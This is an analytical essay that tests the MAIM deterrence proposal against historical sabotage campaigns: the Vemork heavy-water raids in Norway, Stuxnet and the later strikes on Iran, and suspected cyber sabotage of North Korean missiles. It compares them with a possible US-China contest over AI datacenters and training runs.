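In the mildest act of sabotage, Jomar Brun, the engineer who ran heavy water production, secretly added castor oil to the equipment, which made the liquid foam and reduced output. This looked like a technical fault to the Germans. Brun escaped to Britain that autumn and used his knowledge of the building to help Allied planners.

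In the first raid, on November 19, 1942, British army engineers set out for Vemork in two gliders. Both gliders crashed, along with one of the aircraft towing them. Forty-one men died, including survivors whom the Germans executed. The raid caused no delay, and it alerted the Germans, who worked out what the target was and added mines, floodlights and guards.

On the night of February 27, 1943, nine British-trained Norwegians got into the basement and blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water. Nobody was hurt, and about 500 kg of heavy water drained away. The raiders wore British uniforms and left a submachine gun behind because they wanted the Germans to blame British soldiers and spare the local population. They approached in secret but, unlike saboteurs who want deniability, made it clear who had sent them.

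The Germans knew exactly what had happened, and they had the plant running again after about two months. Replacing the lost stock at 100 kg a month would take another five months, so the raid delayed Germany by roughly seven months.

The Germans changed course only after an open attack. On November 16, 1943, more than 140 American bombers dropped over 700 bombs on Vemork. Most missed, the heavy water cells in the basement survived, and more than 20 Norwegian civilians died. The Norwegian government in exile protested. But the raid convinced the Germans that the bombers would keep coming, so they decided to give up production at Vemork and move what was left to Germany.

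That decision gave the saboteurs an easier target, because the shipment had to cross Lake Tinn by ferry. On February 20, 1944, Norwegian agents sank the ferry with a time bomb, killing 14 Norwegians and four Germans. About half a tonne of heavy water, much of it diluted, went down with the ship. The campaign had gone from covert sabotage to open bombing and back, and its last covert step worked because the bombing had forced the Germans to move their stock by boat.

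Historians still argue about how much the sabotage in Norway mattered. Kurt Diebner, a leader of the German project, said after the war that the loss of Norwegian heavy water was the main reason Germany never had a working reactor. But the German leadership had decided in 1942 not to attempt a crash program for a bomb. A government that thought its survival depended on the reactor would probably have built more heavy water plants. The Allies also had nothing to fear from escalation, because they were already fighting an all-out war against Germany.

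### Stuxnet at Natanz

Iran is the closest of the three cases to MAIM, and the one Hendrycks and Khoja chose for comparison. The Stuxnet worm attacked the enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the type needed for reactor fuel or bombs. It changed the speed of the centrifuges for a few minutes, then again about a month later, while switching off the alarms that would have alerted the operators. Journalists and researchers widely attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially admitted writing it.

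The standard estimate of the damage comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that tracks nuclear programs. Using international inspectors' reports, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. In a follow-up covered by Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), they rounded the total to 9,000. A thousand out of 9,000 is 11%, which is very probably the basis for Abecassis's claim, in MIRI's critique of MAIM, that Stuxnet affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have.

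Abecassis describes the figure as a share of the machines Stuxnet could have hit, but 9,000 is the number of machines in the whole plant. The worm attacked only where it found certain equipment, and most of the visible trouble was in one module of 2,952 centrifuges. If Stuxnet could have hit only that module, 1,000 machines would be about 34% of the possible targets.

Other counts of the damage differ too. Iran disconnected 1,804 centrifuges in the same module, or 21% of the plant's centrifuges, though they may not all have been broken. At the end of 2010 Ralph Langner, a German industrial control systems specialist who had analyzed the code, expected the true number of damaged centrifuges to be far above 984 (six groups of 164) because the attack worked slowly and was continuing.

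Some of the 1,000 centrifuges might have broken anyway. Albright and colleagues report that these centrifuges could fail at a rate of about 10% a year in normal use, which is a little over 200 every three months for a plant of this size. A thousand in one winter is far above normal, but the researchers could not rule out a bad batch of parts. Iran's engineers had the same difficulty, because the sabotage was designed to look like ordinary equipment failure.

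*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, including a working copy of a group of centrifuges for testing. The disguise lasted about a year. In November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic agency said that "Westerners" had sent the virus more than a year earlier, and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. By then security researchers outside Iran had found Stuxnet and published much of its code.

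### How much time Iran lost

The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials thought the cyber campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. A delay of that size is hard to find in published data. Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were breaking, and it stayed up. Inspectors' files showed Iranian scientists hurrying to replace broken machines despite international sanctions, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Israel National News.

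The two accounts measure different things. In the passages that Iran Times quotes, Albright and his co-authors conclude that Stuxnet helped slow the plant's expansion but did not delay the buildup of enriched uranium. Iran had many centrifuges that were not yet enriching, so it could lose a thousand and still produce more. They also thought Iran might have had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. By their count, it had already used about 11,000, so each broken machine reduced a limited supply.

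Ivanka Barzashka was more skeptical. The abstract of her 2013 paper, *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and suggests that Stuxnet may have benefited Iran on balance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she argued that the attack made the Iranians more careful about protecting their facilities and let them work quietly while the rest of the world believed they had suffered a major setback.

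Iran did not stop enriching uranium. Its stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*. The stockpile shrank only after the 2015 nuclear agreement, when Iran gave up about 98% of it in exchange for sanctions relief. Sabotage may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but sanctions and the election of a new president in 2013 mattered at least as much.

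### Killings, explosions and higher enrichment

The covert campaign did not escalate steadily from mild to severe. Assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between January 2010 and January 2012, starting while Stuxnet was still spreading. Iran blamed Israel. Iran also appears to have retaliated in kind, since American officials attributed to it a wave of cyberattacks on US banks and the destruction of data at the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012.

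A second wave of sabotage came after President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement in 2018. An explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz in July 2020. That November, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the father of Iran's past weapons work. In April 2021 a blackout hit the enrichment plant at Natanz. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* explains that losing power could do lasting harm because centrifuges have to slow down gradually, and a sudden stop can shake them to pieces.

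This time Iran reacted by stepping up its nuclear program, the opposite of what the saboteurs wanted. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20% and limits on inspections. Five days after the blackout, Iran began enriching to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. It also announced a new centrifuge hall inside a mountain near Natanz to replace the building it had lost.

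Iran also wanted bargaining power in talks about reviving the agreement, and it might have raised enrichment without the attacks. Still, the timing suggests that sabotage gave Iran's hardliners an argument they could use. These later attacks were also hardly secret. Iran knew it had been attacked, blamed Israel within hours or days, and defied the attackers even though it understood what they wanted it to stop.

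### The open strikes and what followed

On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined about a week later. The American operation used 125 aircraft against Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets*. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran* reports that Iran's missile attacks on Israel killed 31 people and shut down an oil refinery.

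The attackers and the inspectors gave very different estimates of the delay.

| Who made the estimate | Setback to Iran's program |
|---|---|
| Leaked assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency | Months, not years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Enrichment could resume in a "matter of months" |
| Pentagon, July 2 | One to two years |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | "Years" to rebuild the three sites |
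| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" for the ability to build nuclear weapons |

Most of these estimates come from the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. They vary partly because people were answering different questions, and restarting a few centrifuges is much quicker than rebuilding three plants. But the governments that did the bombing also publicly gave the longest estimates, while a leaked assessment from inside one of them was among the shortest. After an open attack, the attacker knows that the target noticed, but even after this very closely watched bombing raid, the attackers could not agree on what they had achieved.

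The strikes also made Iran's nuclear program harder to monitor. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had let no inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that month that nobody had verified Iran's stock of enriched uranium, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Before the strikes, that stock included about 440 kg enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

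A much larger war began on February 28, 2026. The United States and Israel launched nearly 900 strikes in under 12 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to News Times' *Timeline* (2026). The targets now included government buildings and the armed forces. The war was at the top level of MAIM's escalation ladder, broader hostilities. Iranian drones hit Amazon's datacenters during the war. Direct fighting lasted until April 8, according to Geo News' *Timeline* (2026), and a standoff at sea followed.

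A deal announced in June collapsed within weeks. *Trump says no Iran deal* (Croucher, 2026) describes a later Qatari plan under which Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed sites while the United States lifted its blockade of Iranian ports. At the beginning of December, the war was in its tenth month and the uranium was still unaccounted for. President Trump said then that the United States no longer needed an agreement, and Iranian officials said they had specific plans to force an end to the blockade, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

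### Whether covert action postponed the bombing or prepared it

There is a good case that Stuxnet delayed an Israeli attack on Iran. Israeli leaders were seriously considering a strike in those years, like the one Israel had carried out on an Iraqi reactor in 1981. A chapter published by the Carnegie Endowment suggests that the worm may have dissuaded them, which allowed time for the diplomatic deal that followed. Stuxnet had only a small effect on Iran's uranium stockpile, but it could still have given Israeli leaders a reason to wait if they believed it was working.

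By 2025, Israel was using its covert network in Iran, built to avoid a war, to prepare for open attack. Israeli agents had smuggled drones into Iran and used them against air defenses and missile launchers in the first hours of the twelve-day campaign. Israel had also learned from years of spying where Iran's scientists lived, and it killed more than a dozen of them during the campaign.

Covert action against Iran seems to have had different results at different times. Between 2010 and 2015, negotiators used the delay to reach an agreement that removed most of Iran's enriched uranium. After 2018 there was no agreement to work toward, and Iran used the delay to enrich further and build deeper underground. This only partly supports the argument for starting with covert action, because covert action can postpone a war, but somebody has to use the extra time to settle the dispute.

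### North Korea's missiles

Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried something like Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear program at about the same time as the attack on Iran, but failed because it couldn't get the code onto the machines. North Korea had few connections to the outside world and let in few visitors.

In March 2017 David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile program. Soon afterwards an unusual number of missiles exploded, veered off course or broke up. The Musudan, a medium-range missile, had the worst record, failing seven of its eight tests in 2016.

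Several missile experts doubted that hacking caused the Musudan's failures. North Korea was rushing an unproven design, which its engineers had never flown before, through a series of tests only weeks apart. Its older missiles flew much more reliably over the same period, which is hard to explain if the Americans could disrupt launches generally. The Americans might still have tampered with parts for a single type of missile.

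The test record can't show whether sabotage caused the failures unless we know how often the missile would have failed without it. If the natural failure rate was 50%, the chance of at least seven failures in eight tests is only about 3.5%, which would make sabotage look likely. If the natural rate was 75%, the chance is about 37%, and the failures would not be surprising. The natural rate is not publicly known, and the Americans may not have known it either, in which case they faced the same problem as the saboteur of a training run.

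Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an investigation in late 2016 into whether the United States was sabotaging his launches, which would mean he suspected both an attack and its source. He could also see how every launch turned out, while a company with a disappointing model has no comparable set of results to examine.

North Korea gave up on the Musudan and switched to a different missile engine. On July 4, 2017, less than nine months after the last Musudan failure, it tested its first intercontinental missile. A missile it tested that November appeared able to reach anywhere in the United States. If hacking did destroy the Musudans, it may have pushed North Korea toward a better design sooner.

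### Why no open strike followed

After covert sabotage failed against North Korea, President Trump threatened the country with "fire and fury" in August 2017, and officials discussed a limited strike. Sanctions followed instead, and then a summit in Singapore in June 2018, although the ladder implies that failed sabotage should lead to something harsher.

Everyone knew that North Korea could do terrible damage in retaliation. About half of South Korea's people live in and around Seoul, which is within range of artillery just across the border. This threat had weighed on President Clinton in 1994, when his administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea had no nuclear weapons then, but by 2017 it had tested several. South Korea's president, whose citizens would have been the first to die, also said publicly that nobody could start a war on the peninsula without his country's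 consent.

Covert sabotage achieved less than its planners had hoped in both Iran and North Korea, but only Iran was bombed. Iran could hurt its attackers, but they thought they could bear it. This suggests that the failure of covert sabotage does not by itself lead a government to attack openly, and that the retaliation it expects matters more. This also weakens the threat of open attack that is meant to back up covert sabotage. North Korea had good reason to think that no missiles would follow the hacking, and none did.

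### Comparison with American and Chinese AI

| | Norway | Iran | North Korea | US-China AI contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation the attacker faced | Little beyond the existing war | Missiles, drones and cyberattacks | Artillery on Seoul, nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons |
| Concentration of targets | One plant | A few enrichment sites | Scattered and partly hidden | A few giant datacenters and many smaller ones |
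| Recovery from covert sabotage | About seven months | Disputed, from almost nothing to two years | A new missile in under nine months | Days to about three months per training run |
| Owner | Private company under occupation | State | State | Mostly private companies |
| Time the attackers had | 15 months | About 16 years before open strikes | About three years | Possibly months |

In their ability to retaliate, the United States and China are much more like North Korea than Iran. A covert campaign between them might therefore go on for years without leading to bombing. That is reassuring, but the sabotage might also fail throughout that time, in which case MAIM would not have stopped anything.

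The past targets were also physical, unlike AI models. Germany could replace the heavy water lost in Lake Tinn only by making more, whereas a developer can keep copies of a model elsewhere. Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to heavy water, but here too partial damage has modest effects. If sabotage disabled 11% of a developer's chips for six months, the developer would lose about 20 days of work.

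An AI project can usually recover from a power cut more easily than an enrichment plant can. The blackout at Natanz could wreck centrifuges, but chips normally survive a sudden loss of power, and engineers can resume training from a saved copy of the model.

Norsk Hydro is the only private company among the past targets, and its staff was its greatest weakness. Brun helped the Allies because an occupying power had taken over his plant. Engineers at an AI company have no such grievance, but some may fear what they are building, and a foreign intelligence service could approach those engineers. Private ownership matters even more after an attack. Iran's government could order its scientists to replace a thousand centrifuges and keep quiet, and Kim could order an investigation, but an American company might not tell Washington that it had been attacked.

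Time is the most worrying difference. The Allies' successful raid came 100 days after their failed glider raid. If an intelligence recursion took six months, and a rival again needed two months to notice it and begin an operation, about 120 days would remain. At the wartime pace, that would be enough for one failure and one more attempt. Stuxnet needed a much earlier start. Researchers later found a version that was in use by 2007, two years before the damage at Natanz.

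### What three cases cannot prove

The three campaigns are unrepresentative because they are all famous. Historians can study sabotage only after somebody has exposed it, so any list would omit campaigns hidden so well that the victims still blame their own engineers. The argument for covert sabotage depends on that kind of success. Most campaigns that failed before doing any damage are also missing. The three may therefore make covert sabotage look better or worse than it is.

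No one can know for certain what would have happened without the sabotage, either. Germany might have failed to build a reactor even with all the heavy water it wanted. Without Stuxnet, Israel might have bombed Natanz in 2010, or might never have bombed it. In each case several pressures acted at once, and people who took part had reasons to exaggerate or play down the effects of sabotage.

In all three campaigns, the attackers were among the United States, Britain, Israel and their allies, and they usually faced a weaker country. None of the cases shows how the United States would respond to a campaign that threatened its leading industry, or how China would behave as attacker or victim.

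These cases would be too few to estimate the risk of war even if they had been chosen at random. Norway must be excluded because the war began before the sabotage. That leaves two campaigns, one of which led to open strikes. With one case out of two, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying risk runs from about 1% to about 99%.
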